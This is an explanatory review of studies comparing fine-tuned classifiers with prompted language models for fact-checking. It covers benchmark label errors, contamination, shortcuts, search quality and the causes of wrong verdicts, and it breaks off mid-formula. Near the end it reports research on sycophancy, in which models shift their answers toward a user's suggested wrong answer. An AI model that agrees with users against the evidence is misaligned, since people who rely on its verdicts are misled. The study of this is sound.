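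To find suspect labels without rereading every example, Seo and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for a verdict and reasons on each one. At least one of the four models disagreed with the human label on 40% of the examples. GPT-4o-mini then graded the reasons for completeness, coherence and sound inference, and the researchers kept only the 344 examples where the reasons met all three criteria. Two of the researchers read each of these and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the example was debatable.

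Seo and colleagues found that 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 examples they reviewed, the language model had made a mistake. One ambiguous example depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for the football club Manchester United. A model that knows this will say that the article supports the statement, but an annotator who doesn't may reasonably disagree. They corrected the wrong labels, set the ambiguous examples aside, and called the remaining 1,590 examples ClearFacts.

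The changes reordered the models. The top five of the nine in the ranking had these macro-F1 scores, out of 100 and without worked examples:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with reasoning training from DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with reasoning training from DeepSeek-R1 | 69.7 | 81.7 |

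MiniCheck's score improved, but it fell from second place to fifth because the scores of the language models around it improved more.

This method could favour language models. Suppose an annotator has wrongly labelled a statement as supported. If MiniCheck labels it unsupported but all four language models label it supported, nobody rereads the example, and MiniCheck's correct answer counts as an error. If a language model labels it unsupported and gives good reasons, the annotator's label is likely to change. The people who reread the examples also saw the model's reasons, with the unconvincing ones filtered out, and this may have swayed them.

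As precautions, Seo and colleagues left the four models used for flagging out of the ranking, and changed a label only when both readers judged the model's reasoning correct and found nothing debatable. They acknowledge that errors may remain among the 1,405 examples that nobody reread, but say that preliminary experiments suggested there were few. They also warn against applying their 16% figure to the full benchmarks, because they had filtered and rebalanced the sample first.

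Leaving out the flagging models is only a partial remedy. OpenAI made o1 as well as two of the flagging models, and models from one company may well make the same mistakes. The scores on the ambiguous examples suggest that o1 did share some mistakes with the flagging models. Against the original labels, o1 scored 9.4 on these examples and MiniCheck scored 30.9, while random guessing would score about 50. Seo and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks treat ambiguous cases differently. But an example could reach this set only if a language model disagreed with its label, so other language models were likely to disagree with it too. Removing these examples was therefore bound to help o1 more than MiniCheck. MiniCheck's low score suggests that many of the labels were doubtful, although MiniCheck was trained partly on data written by Llama 3.1 405B, one of the flagging models.

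The change in ranking is therefore weaker evidence for language models than it first appears. The paper's results with worked examples are stronger.

### Worked examples and longer chains of reasoning

Seo and colleagues wrote nine worked examples and added them to every language model's prompt, and the scores of 11 of the 12 models rose. GPT-4o went from 83.3 to 87.3, and o1 reached 88.7, the best result in the study and 7.5 points above MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues suggest that examples show borderline cases that are hard to cover in an instruction. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

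The lead over MiniCheck varied greatly with the source of the statements. After the corrections, the macro-F1 scores were:

| Source of the statements | o1, zero-shot | o1, few-shot | MiniCheck 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact (11 datasets) | 85.4 | 90.9 | 86.7 |
| Hover | 84.6 | 87.9 | 76.8 |
| CoverBench | 81.9 | 78.5 | 60.0 |

LLM-AggreFact, where MiniCheck beat zero-shot o1, mostly tests whether a passage supports a sentence written by a language model. Hover's claims require facts from several Wikipedia articles. For example, to check that two actors were born in the same city, a model has to find both birthplaces and compare them. CoverBench includes financial tables and structured data, and MiniCheck scored only about 10 points above random guessing there. Claims in SciFact, the remaining benchmark, are scientific and usually need less of this kind of reasoning, and few-shot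 o1 led by only about 3 points.

The corrected labels can't explain these gaps, because few-shot o1 still led MiniCheck with the original labels, by 3.0 points on LLM-AggreFact, 9.8 on Hover and 16.4 on CoverBench. But o1's prompt included nine examples, some of them from multi-step training data that Seo and colleagues had created, while MiniCheck was not adapted in any comparable way. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, ClearCheck, partly on such data, it scored 83.8 overall.

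The language model's size also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, which is about the same size as MiniCheck, scored 73.9 with the worked examples, compared with MiniCheck's 81.2. The study supports using large language models for complicated claims, but it gives no reason to replace a specialised verifier with a general model of the same size. It didn't test any classifier of BERT's size.

### Llama 3 on PolitiFact's claims

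Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, a paper presented in April 2025, did include a BERT-style classifier. They collected 17,856 claims by public figures that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and January 2024. Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters received the claim, the speaker, the context and one worked example per label. For most claims they also received up to ten snippets from a web search that left out fact-checking sites. Each model wrote an analysis, then a verdict, then a short explanation. With the snippets, the macro-F1 scores were:

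| Model | Five labels | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.259 | 0.390 | 0.647 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.278 | 0.448 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.351 | 0.550 | 0.747 |

Bigger models did better throughout, but even the largest was poor at PolitiFact's finer distinctions, such as the one between "true" and "mostly true".

The fine-tuned classifier was ModernBERT, an updated BERT that can read 8,192 tokens instead of 512, so the snippets fit. Given the same information as the language models, it got 31.7% of the verdicts right with five labels, 49.1% with three and 69.6% with two. The 70B model got 35.7%, 57.8% and 72.1%. Elsewhere the paper gives the 70B model slightly higher scores for what seems to be the same task, so the exact size of its lead is uncertain.

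The classifier may have been a weak baseline. In the three-label version, 47.3% of all claims are labeled "mostly false". If the test claims had a similar mix, always answering "mostly false" would have scored within two points of ModernBERT. Given only the claim, ModernBERT got 36.3% right, which is worse than always giving that one answer, so something may have gone wrong in training. The X-Fact study had the opposite problem, because its fine-tuned language models had learned almost nothing.

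The Llama models may also have memorized some of the fact-checks. Their training data runs to December 2023, later than nearly all the claims, and may have included PolitiFact's own articles. Keeping fact-checking sites out of the search doesn't address this. The 70B model scored 0.722 on the two-label task without any snippets and only 0.747 with them, so most of its performance came from information learned in training or from cues in the claim, such as who was speaking. Information learned in training may help when someone repeats an old falsehood, but it doesn't cover events that happened afterward.

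### The models of 2026

We found no published study that compares Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with a fine-tuned classifier on the same claims. Their close predecessors have been tested, but either alone or against other language models or larger specialised systems.

*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems? (2026)* reports a small test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, the collection that Cao and colleagues used. With evidence selected by people, Opus got 87.3% right. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 72.4% and DeBERTa 65.6%, though on a different set of claims. Opus got 81.0% right from the claim alone, perhaps because AVeriTeC has been public for years. With evidence from a simple keyword search, it got only 38.1% right, less than half its accuracy without any evidence. Although Opus is a much better model than ChatGPT, it was as vulnerable to poor evidence as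 ChatGPT had been with random passages.

Testing on recent claims makes it less likely that a model remembers the answers from its training. *VeriTaS (2026)* describes a benchmark that adds new claims over time, including claims about images and videos. On the latest quarter's claims, Claude Opus 4.6 made the smallest errors, both with and without search. It did better than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two fact-checking systems built around language models, DEFAME and LOKI. This suggests that a better general model can outperform a more elaborate pipeline, but it doesn't show how language models compare with fine-tuned classifiers.

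*SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on claims from scientific papers, with a table or figure as the evidence. Claude Fable 5 had a macro-F1 of 86.3, compared with 84.5 for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. Fable 5 later scored 98.0 on the official test, where most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with an altered copy. Bao and colleagues improved this score by pairing identically worded claims and labelling as "supported" whichever one the model rated higher. A fact-checker does not have an altered copy of every table to compare, so 86.3 is the more realistic figure.

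Bao and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 596 examples. It then labelled both versions correctly for 84.7% of the claims in a held-out set, up from 77.8% before fine-tuning. A combination of larger models with no training on the task reached 93.1%, using the matching trick. The general models did better here, but the fine-tuned model had very little training data.

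Frontier models and specialised ones compete most closely on LLM-AggreFact. According to *LLM-AggreFact's A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the ranking tests models without worked examples. Each model's score is its average balanced accuracy across 11 datasets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported statements that a model accepts and the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. In 2024, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B led the ranking, ahead of much larger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

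*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that "decision models" held the top five places by 15 November 2026, with scores from 78.5 to 79.5. Much like a classifier, a decision model answers a closed question with a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. But the top three each have 27 billion parameters, nearly 250 times as many as the smaller BERT, and can handle questions on any subject.

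Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed frontier language model and two commercial decision models on 2,992 of the claims. The language model scored 79.6, and the decision models scored 78.7 and 77.8. Their own product, which combines all three, scored 80.0, but they concede that its lead over the language model alone is not statistically significant. They sell the product, and the language model's result doesn't help them promote it.

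*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, one of the five leading decision models, on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Astra scored 73.8 and Jev 73.3. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4.5 points in Jev's favour to 5.6 points in Astra's, so either could be better. Jev's score changed by 0.8 points between two runs on the same claims, which is more than the gap between the models. Do Rosario and Atef also ran MiniCheck, but excluded it because it scored far below the others and they couldn't tell whether their own setup had caused the low score.

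Astra may be able to do better than this. Do Rosario and Atef gave it no worked examples and told it to answer with only a label, and on 407 of the 495 claims it did no measurable reasoning before answering. A higher reasoning setting added only 0.3 points, but they did not try a prompt that encouraged reasoning.

Errors in the labels may also hide a difference between the models. Astra and Jev both disagreed with the labels on 66 claims, or 13%. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or debatable labels in a sample drawn largely from the same datasets, so some of these 66 verdicts may be right. If so, neither model could score much higher without repeating the annotators' mistakes, and a better judge would be hard to recognise.

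Astra and Jev had nearly equal scores but made different errors, disagreeing on 15.2% of the claims. Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern with their unnamed frontier model, which caught 79.5% of unsupported claims, while the two decision models caught about 67%. But the frontier model also wrongly rejected about 20% of the supported claims, roughly twice as many as the decision models did.

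Which kind of model is better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. At September 2026 prices, checking 1,000 claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra. For a company screening millions of routine chatbot answers, catching more unsupported claims with Astra may not be worth paying 187 times as much. A newsroom with 20 claims to check before publication would spend about 18 cents on Astra, and would have good reason to prefer it.

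## How much do the results depend on the test?

Details of a test can determine whether a fine-tuned classifier or a language model scores higher. The data may contain a shortcut that only a classifier trained on it can learn, or the test claims may be unlike any the classifier trained on. Poor search results can mislead a good judge, and a language model's training text may have included the published fact-check.

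### A verdict that needs no judgement

In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Gaurav Kumar compared fine-tuned models with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on SciFact, a collection of expert-written biomedical claims with evidence from research abstracts. The fine-tuned models included one classifier, BioLinkBERT. The table gives their F1 scores on 450 test examples. The last column is the average for "supported" and "refuted" only.

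| Model | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information | Macro-F1 | Average of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 82.6 |
| BioLinkBERT, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 75.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 87.7 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 89.1 | 69.5 | 77.9 | 82.1 |

By macro-F1, BioLinkBERT beats both GPT models. Without "not enough information", it comes last of the four.

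Every fine-tuned model scored 100 on the "not enough information" verdict because Kumar gave the models only the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. Claims with that label have no such sentences, so the evidence field was blank in all 243 of their training examples and in none of the other 765. A model could therefore get the verdict right by detecting the blank field, without using the claim. This problem comes from leaving out the rest of the abstract, although Kumar describes it as a flaw in SciFact. A test that supplied whole abstracts wouldn't have it.

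One of these claims was "Statins increase blood cholesterol". GPT-4o answered "refuted". Statins do lower cholesterol, but the answer was wrong under the test's rules because the claim came with no evidence. Kumar credits fine-tuning with teaching models to rely on evidence instead of prior knowledge, but a model that had only learned to spot a blank evidence field would have given the same answers.

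HealthVer, the other dataset in the study, doesn't have this shortcut. Its claims come from real health questions, and those labelled "not enough information" are paired with relevant but inconclusive evidence. The fine-tuned models still scored higher. After fine-tuning on 1,008 HealthVer examples, Mistral-7B had a macro-F1 of 65.2 and BioLinkBERT 62.4, compared with 53.2 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for GPT-5. With all 10,590 training examples, BioLinkBERT reached 81.9.

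This is good evidence that training on a dataset's own labels helps, but weaker evidence about what GPT-5 can do. GPT-5 recognised only 8.8% of the supported claims, mostly because it answered "not enough information" too often. Kumar gave it no worked examples to show how strong HealthVer's annotators expected the evidence to be, and ran it with minimal reasoning. His program also counted any reply it couldn't recognise as "not enough information", which may have increased the number of those answers.

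The same verdict caused the opposite result in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026). The paper compared Qwen3 8B, a small language model, with a version of DeBERTa trained on general entailment data and FEVER. On 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, Qwen3 had a macro-F1 of 0.794 and DeBERTa had 0.316.

Qwen3 read five evidence sentences together, whereas DeBERTa read them one at a time and gave each a probability of entailing the claim, contradicting it or being neutral. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues then left out the neutral probabilities and calculated

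P(support) = E / (E + C)

where E is the sum of the entailment probabilities, weighted by each sentence's relevance, and C is the same sum for contradiction. The verdict was "supported" if the result was at least 0.52 and "contradicted" if it was 0.48 or less. Only the narrow gap between them produced "not enough evidence". For one claim, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral, but the remaining 3% leaned slightly towards entailment, so the verdict was "supported".

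Half the test claims were labelled "not enough evidence", and with this rule DeBERTa found only 5% of them. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues had chosen the 0.52 threshold using only supported and contradicted claims, so the tuning did not reward a wider gap. On the test claims from SciFact, which also had only those two labels, DeBERTa got 74.3% right, about the same as the three language models in the study (70% to 78%). The large overall gap between DeBERTa and the language models therefore reflects the formula more than DeBERTa's ability to read evidence.

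### Predicting the verdict from the claim alone

A more common shortcut is in the wording of the claims. Researchers look for it with a claim-only baseline, a model that predicts the verdict from the claim alone. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) report in *Get Your Vitamin C!* that such a model got 61.7% right on FEVER, where guessing would get about 33%. The people who wrote FEVER's claims evidently phrased true and false ones differently.

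A classifier trained on FEVER can learn these habits, unlike a prompted language model that hasn't seen the dataset. This could easily explain a small lead. In 2023, for example, the fine-tuned FiD beat FLAN-T5 on FEVER by eight claims in 1,000.

Dataset designers can make it harder to guess a verdict from the claim alone. On *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER that includes tables, a model that saw only the claim got 58% right, barely more than the 56% from always giving the most common verdict. Schuster and colleagues paired each claim with two contrasting passages, only one of which supports it. The correct verdict on a claim then depends on the passage, so a model has to read the evidence to do better than chance.

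### Claims from a different source

Kumar also tested each fine-tuned model on the dataset it hadn't trained on. BioLinkBERT trained on SciFact had a macro-F1 of 31.5 on HealthVer, compared with GPT-4o's 53.2. It had learned to identify "not enough information" claims by their blank evidence, which HealthVer doesn't have, so it correctly labelled only one of HealthVer's 727 claims of that type. When trained on HealthVer instead, BioLinkBERT scored 53.3 on SciFact after 1,008 examples and 60.8 after all 10,590, compared with GPT-4o's 85.6.

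On both datasets, BioLinkBERT beat GPT-4o when it had been trained on claims from the same source and lost by more than 20 points when it hadn't, although the subject was biomedicine in each case. This difference in training data may explain much of the disagreement between studies.

*Less Can be More* (Bell, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen at an earlier step of fact-checking, when models judge whether a sentence contains a factual claim at all. On political speeches, debates and published fact-checks, fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.911 and a system built on GPT-3.5 had 0.815. On tweets, BERT labeled almost everything a claim. Its accuracy was 63.3%, no better than answering "yes" to every tweet, while the GPT-3.5 system's was 68.0%. All the training sentences from fact-checks were claims, so BERT may have learned to label anything unlike a speech as a claim.

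The broadest comparison across sources is *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (August 2026), in which Aida Usmanova and colleagues ran nine systems on four datasets: AVeriTeC, SciFact, ClimateFEVER and ClimateCheck. ClimateFEVER has climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia. ClimateCheck has social-media posts about the climate, which systems check against 394,269 scientific abstracts.

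The simplest systems were random guessing and two versions of logistic regression, an old statistical method that here uses only the words in the claim. Usmanova and colleagues also fine-tuned two relatives of BERT, DistilRoBERTa and Longformer, again on the claim alone. The language models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, tested with and without search results. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, the two best systems in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC, did their own searches. Some of the macro-F1 scores were:

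| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression (TF-IDF) | no | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | no | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| AIC CTU | yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
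| SANCTUARY | yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |

SANCTUARY was by far the best system on SciFact, but on ClimateCheck it did slightly worse than random guessing. On ClimateCheck, every trained model that saw only the claim, even one that just counted words, beat every system that had evidence from the scientific literature.

The size of SANCTUARY's drop on ClimateCheck is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. SANCTUARY's F1 scores for the three verdicts average 0.51, not the reported 0.31. The same calculation gives Longformer about 0.62, so the claim-only models still score higher, but by a much smaller margin.

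Their win also shows little about fact-checking ability. Logistic regression scored 26.7 points above random guessing on ClimateCheck and only 6.5 on SciFact, so ClimateCheck's labels must be unusually easy to predict from wording. The fine-tuned classifiers had no access to evidence, and the Llama models date from 2024, so the study doesn't compare a good classifier with a current language model. It does show that a system's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another. Rank can change even on the same dataset. AIC CTU won the 2025 competition on AVeriTeC but finished behind the runner-up when Usmanova and colleagues scored both systems' verdicts on it.

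### The same news in another style

A change of style can also make a model's task harder. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, had a language model rewrite fake news in the style of CNN and real news in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. Fine-tuned BERT had clearly been using tone to tell real news from fake, because its F1 score fell by 12.7 points on news from PolitiFact, 5.5 on GossipCop and 24.6 on a third collection, LUN.

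But prompted GPT-3.5 lost 27.5, 16.7 and 20.3 points on the same collections, so BERT lost fewer points on two of the three. The more recent tests in *MANTIS* also showed larger losses for prompted models. A language model with no evidence can rely on little except its memory and the tone of the text, and these rewrites make the tone misleading.

Plain paraphrasing does less damage. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase COVID-19 news and political statements. BERT's F1 score on the COVID-19 news fell from 0.930 to 0.922 with GPT's paraphrases and to 0.877 with those from Pegasus, an older model. Some paraphrases changed the sentiment of the original, so part of the drop may come from changes in meaning. On the political statements, which had six possible labels, BERT's original score of 0.232 was so low that it had little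 room to fall, and it rose slightly, to between 0.238 and 0.251.

### What the search finds

Usmanova and colleagues gave the same language models the same prompt with and without search results as evidence. On ClimateCheck, adding the search results lowered Llama 70B's accuracy by 19.4 points and Llama 8B's by 24.4. On AVeriTeC, adding them raised accuracy by 6.8 and 21.6 points, respectively.

On ClimateCheck, the top five search results contained between 6% and 12% of the relevant abstracts, depending on the search method, whereas AIC CTU's search found 73% on SciFact. Social-media posts and scientific abstracts have few words in common. For a post that began "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", one search returned an unrelated paper about sea-surface temperature.

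The prompt told the language models to answer "not enough information" if the evidence couldn't settle the claim. That is the correct answer for a model given only a paper on an unrelated subject, but the benchmark marks it wrong if the right abstract would have supported the claim. Usmanova and colleagues found that the models' main error on informal or scientific claims was giving this answer too often. Some of these errors occurred because the search failed to find the right evidence, which can't happen with a classifier that uses only the claim.

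When Usmanova and colleagues replaced the search results with hand-picked evidence, the Llama models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. They conclude that better search would help more than a better judge. This conclusion fits the AVeriTeC results well, where Claude Opus 4.8 got more than twice as many claims right with hand-picked evidence as with search results.

Poor search results don't fully explain the low scores on ClimateCheck. Llama 70B got 34.5% of the claims right with search results and about 50% with hand-picked evidence, but 53.9% with no evidence at all. In a sample of 55 ClimateCheck claims, Opus got 33 right with search results, 39 with hand-picked evidence and 38 from the claim alone. Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, which take some sarcastic posts at face value.

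Letting the judge search again improved its accuracy on only one of the two datasets. Usmanova and colleagues allowed Opus to request a second round of results when it was unsure, which it did for about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a slightly larger share of the ClimateCheck claims. The number it judged correctly rose from 24 to 30 of 63 on AVeriTeC but fell from 33 to 31 of 55 on ClimateCheck.

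### Answers seen in advance

A language model may have read a claim's published fact-check in training, as with the Llama models and PolitiFact's claims. Xu and Yan (2025) estimate in *TripleFact* that such contamination raises scores in conventional fake-news tests by up to 23%.

AVeriTeC is an obvious example, because the newest claim in its development set dates from October 2020, years before the training data of current models ends. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Chen and colleagues tested whether newer claims solve the problem. They collected 901 claims that fact-checkers had reviewed in the last three months of 2025, asked six language models to write a fact-check of each claim from memory, and compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the published article. Depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for 17% to 29% of the claims to count as contaminated.

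The models then judged the claims using web search. All six did better on the claims they could already answer from memory. The difference in macro-F1 ranged from 2.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 11.3 for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

Models can judge some of the contaminated claims legitimately, from general knowledge. One such claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it as a human fact-checker would, by recalling that he was born in 2006 and that senators must be at least 30. Claims that a model can settle this way may also be easier for any judge. Memorised answers therefore probably account for only part of the 11.3 points.

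He and colleagues also found 154 claims that were uncontaminated for all six models. The best macro-F1 on these was 55.9, from DeepSeek-V3.2. The highest accuracy was 63.6%, from Gemini 3.0 Flash, but always answering "refuted" would have scored 68.2%. New claims are still hard for these models, even with a search engine.

Another way to test for memorised answers is to change the names. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people and organisations in a claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" becomes "Wannetta", and counts how often the model's verdict changes. A model that relies only on the evidence should give the same verdict both times. *LiveFact* also adds claims about new events every month and varies the date at which the evidence stops. The correct label was "ambiguous" for 3,698 of 4,392 claims when the evidence stopped at least three days before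 the event, but for only 1,489 when it extended up to three days after.

The evidence can also contain the answer, as it did when Fontana and colleagues gave models the fact-checker's article. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes a set of PolitiFact claims whose evidence contains only facts available before the claim appeared. On average, about 18% of the original text was commentary.

### What a fair comparison needs

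A comparison that could settle which kind of model makes fewer errors would have to meet several conditions:

1. Both models receive the same claim and the same evidence, and neither a blank field nor a fact-checker's commentary gives away the verdict. A claim-only baseline shows how much of the score comes from wording.
2. The classifier faces claims from its training source and, separately, from a source it has never seen.
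3. The language model's prompt explains the labelling rules and includes worked examples from the classifier's training data, and the model has room to reason.
4. Researchers report results with hand-picked evidence and with search results separately.
5. The claims are newer than the language model's training data, or a check such as swapping the names shows that it isn't reciting an answer.
6. The results include an F1 score for each verdict. Because so many benchmark labels are wrong or debatable, Usmanova and colleagues advise treating differences of less than about five points as noise.

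The HealthVer test meets more of these conditions than most, and the classifier scored highest on it. But the claims have been public since 2021, and neither GPT model was given a worked example. Repeating the test with a current model, GPT-6 Astra, would cost about $16 for the 1,823 test items at the price do Rosario and Atef reported, plus the cost of processing the worked examples.

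## Why do language models reach wrong verdicts and defend them convincingly?

A language model's wrong verdict and its convincing justification usually have different causes. The verdict may be wrong because the model lacks a fact, favours one label, gives more weight to what it learned in training than to the evidence, or misapplies the dataset's distinctions between labels. The justification is convincing because training makes a model fluent on almost any subject, including those where it can't tell true statements from false ones.

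### Treating the unfamiliar as false

A model's training data ends at a certain date and covers obscure facts thinly even before then. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, show how these gaps can affect verdicts. They gave models bibliographic records, with details such as title, authors, venue and year, and asked whether each publication was real. The main set has 513 real records and 606 fabricated ones, some made by changing a word in a real title or swapping in another paper's authors. Most of the models had to judge from memory. The task is narrower than checking claims in general, but each record amounts to a factual claim that certain people published a certain paper in a certain place.

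Nearly all the real papers date from 2021 to 2023. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, wrongly flagged 41.1% of them as fabricated, and 75.9% of a separate set of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, flagged 12.0% and 7.3% of the recent papers, about the same as for the older ones. Kim and colleagues call this finding preliminary, partly because the two Claude models' training data may have included these records. But that would also suggest that a model's verdict depends heavily on whether the paper was in its training data.

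When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 96.7% of the fabricated records, up from 83.7% without search, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real ones. It tended to flag a record as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real papers. A human fact-checker can make the same mistake by calling a claim false after one fruitless search, when the right verdict would be "not enough information".

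### Leaning towards one label

Some models gave the same verdict almost regardless of the record:

| Model | Fabricated records flagged | Real records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
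| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% |

The Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had F1 scores of about 0.70, which a program would get by flagging every record. Their median stated confidence was 0.95. For DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model, median stated confidence was the same for right and wrong verdicts, so an editor couldn't use it to decide which verdicts to check.

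The two Claude models did much better, and their stated confidence was close to their actual accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to judge records genuine and missed more than half of the fabricated ones. Language models therefore do not all lean towards "fabricated", and not all are as overconfident as the smaller Qwen3 models.

Part of the tendency to flag real records comes from the prompt. In a smaller test with 150 records, Kim and colleagues changed only the prompt's wording, and the share of real records that a given model flagged moved by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the choice of model matters too. The standard prompt defined 14 kinds of fabrication but didn't describe how a genuine record can look odd, which may have encouraged suspicion. Results can also change over time under the same model name. With the same prompt, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2%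 of the real records in May 2026 and 15.4% in September.

Models lean towards other labels in other tests. For example, GPT-5 answered "not enough information" too often on health claims. The evidence for these leanings is strong, because detecting them only requires counting the verdicts, but their causes are much less clear.

### Memory against evidence

The evidence a model receives may conflict with what it learned about the subject in training. When Guan and colleagues gave ChatGPT and FLAN-T5 a made-up sentence as evidence, the models followed it most of the time, even though it was false.

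GPT-4o seems to have relied on memorized information rather than the evidence field when it judged the claim about statins, but it may not have recognized that a blank field called for "not enough information".

Why a model sometimes changes its answer and sometimes doesn't is easier to see with a measure from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to its own original answer and to the suggested one:

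gap = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

As an invented example, suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and a wrong answer, B, a probability of 0.15. The gap between their log probabilities is log 4, or about 1.4. If a suggestion that B is correct changes the probabilities to 0.40 and 0.42, the gap falls by about 1.4 to just below zero, and the model answers B. A model that started with 0.95 and 0.01 would have a gap of about 4.6. The same shift would reduce it to about 3.1, so this model would keep the correct answer even though the suggestion influenced it equally.

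Documents probably affect models in a similar way, although Yao and colleagues inserted people's opinions instead. If so, a model that is very sure of an answer will resist a false web page that contradicts it, but also a correct one if the model's memory is wrong or out of date. Yao and colleagues also found that post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes models hold their answers more firmly, which would strengthen both effects.

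### Where one label ends and the next begins

Hu and colleagues attribute BERT's lead over GPT-3.5 partly to the language model's lack of task-specific knowledge, which BERT learns during fine-tuning. This explanation has the best experimental support of all the proposed causes of wrong verdicts, because researchers have changed only the information they gave the models about the labels and measured the effect on scores. Worked examples helped nearly all of Seo and colleagues' language models, and more specific labels removed most of Claude Sonnet's deficit on the Reddit comments.

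Some "wrong" verdicts are disagreements about what a label means, and more knowledge of the subject wouldn't prevent them. In *HALLMARK*, a record that names a real paper but the wrong conference counts as "hallucinated". A model might correctly write that the paper exists and appeared elsewhere, then label the record "valid". The benchmark would count that verdict as an error even though the reason given was true. When Kim and colleagues rescored the results so that flagging such inaccurate citations of real works counted as a mistake, a different tool ranked first. Academic conferences haven't agreed on what counts as hallucinated either.

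### Why false statements read as well as true ones

In 2025, researchers asked three chatbots for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. The other two gave different titles and years. All three titles sound like dissertations in his field, but every title and year is wrong.

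*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a mathematical account of such errors. In pre-training, a model learns to give high probability to the kind of text that people write. Grammar, spelling and tone follow patterns that recur throughout the training data, so a model learns them well. If a birthday or dissertation title is missing from that data, the model can't work it out from other facts, because it follows no pattern. The model can still write a normal-looking sentence with the wrong date or title in it.

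The account connects writing false statements with failing to recognise them. Imagine sorting statements into true and false using only the model's probabilities. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones, and accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E. Half of the statements to sort are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

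err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

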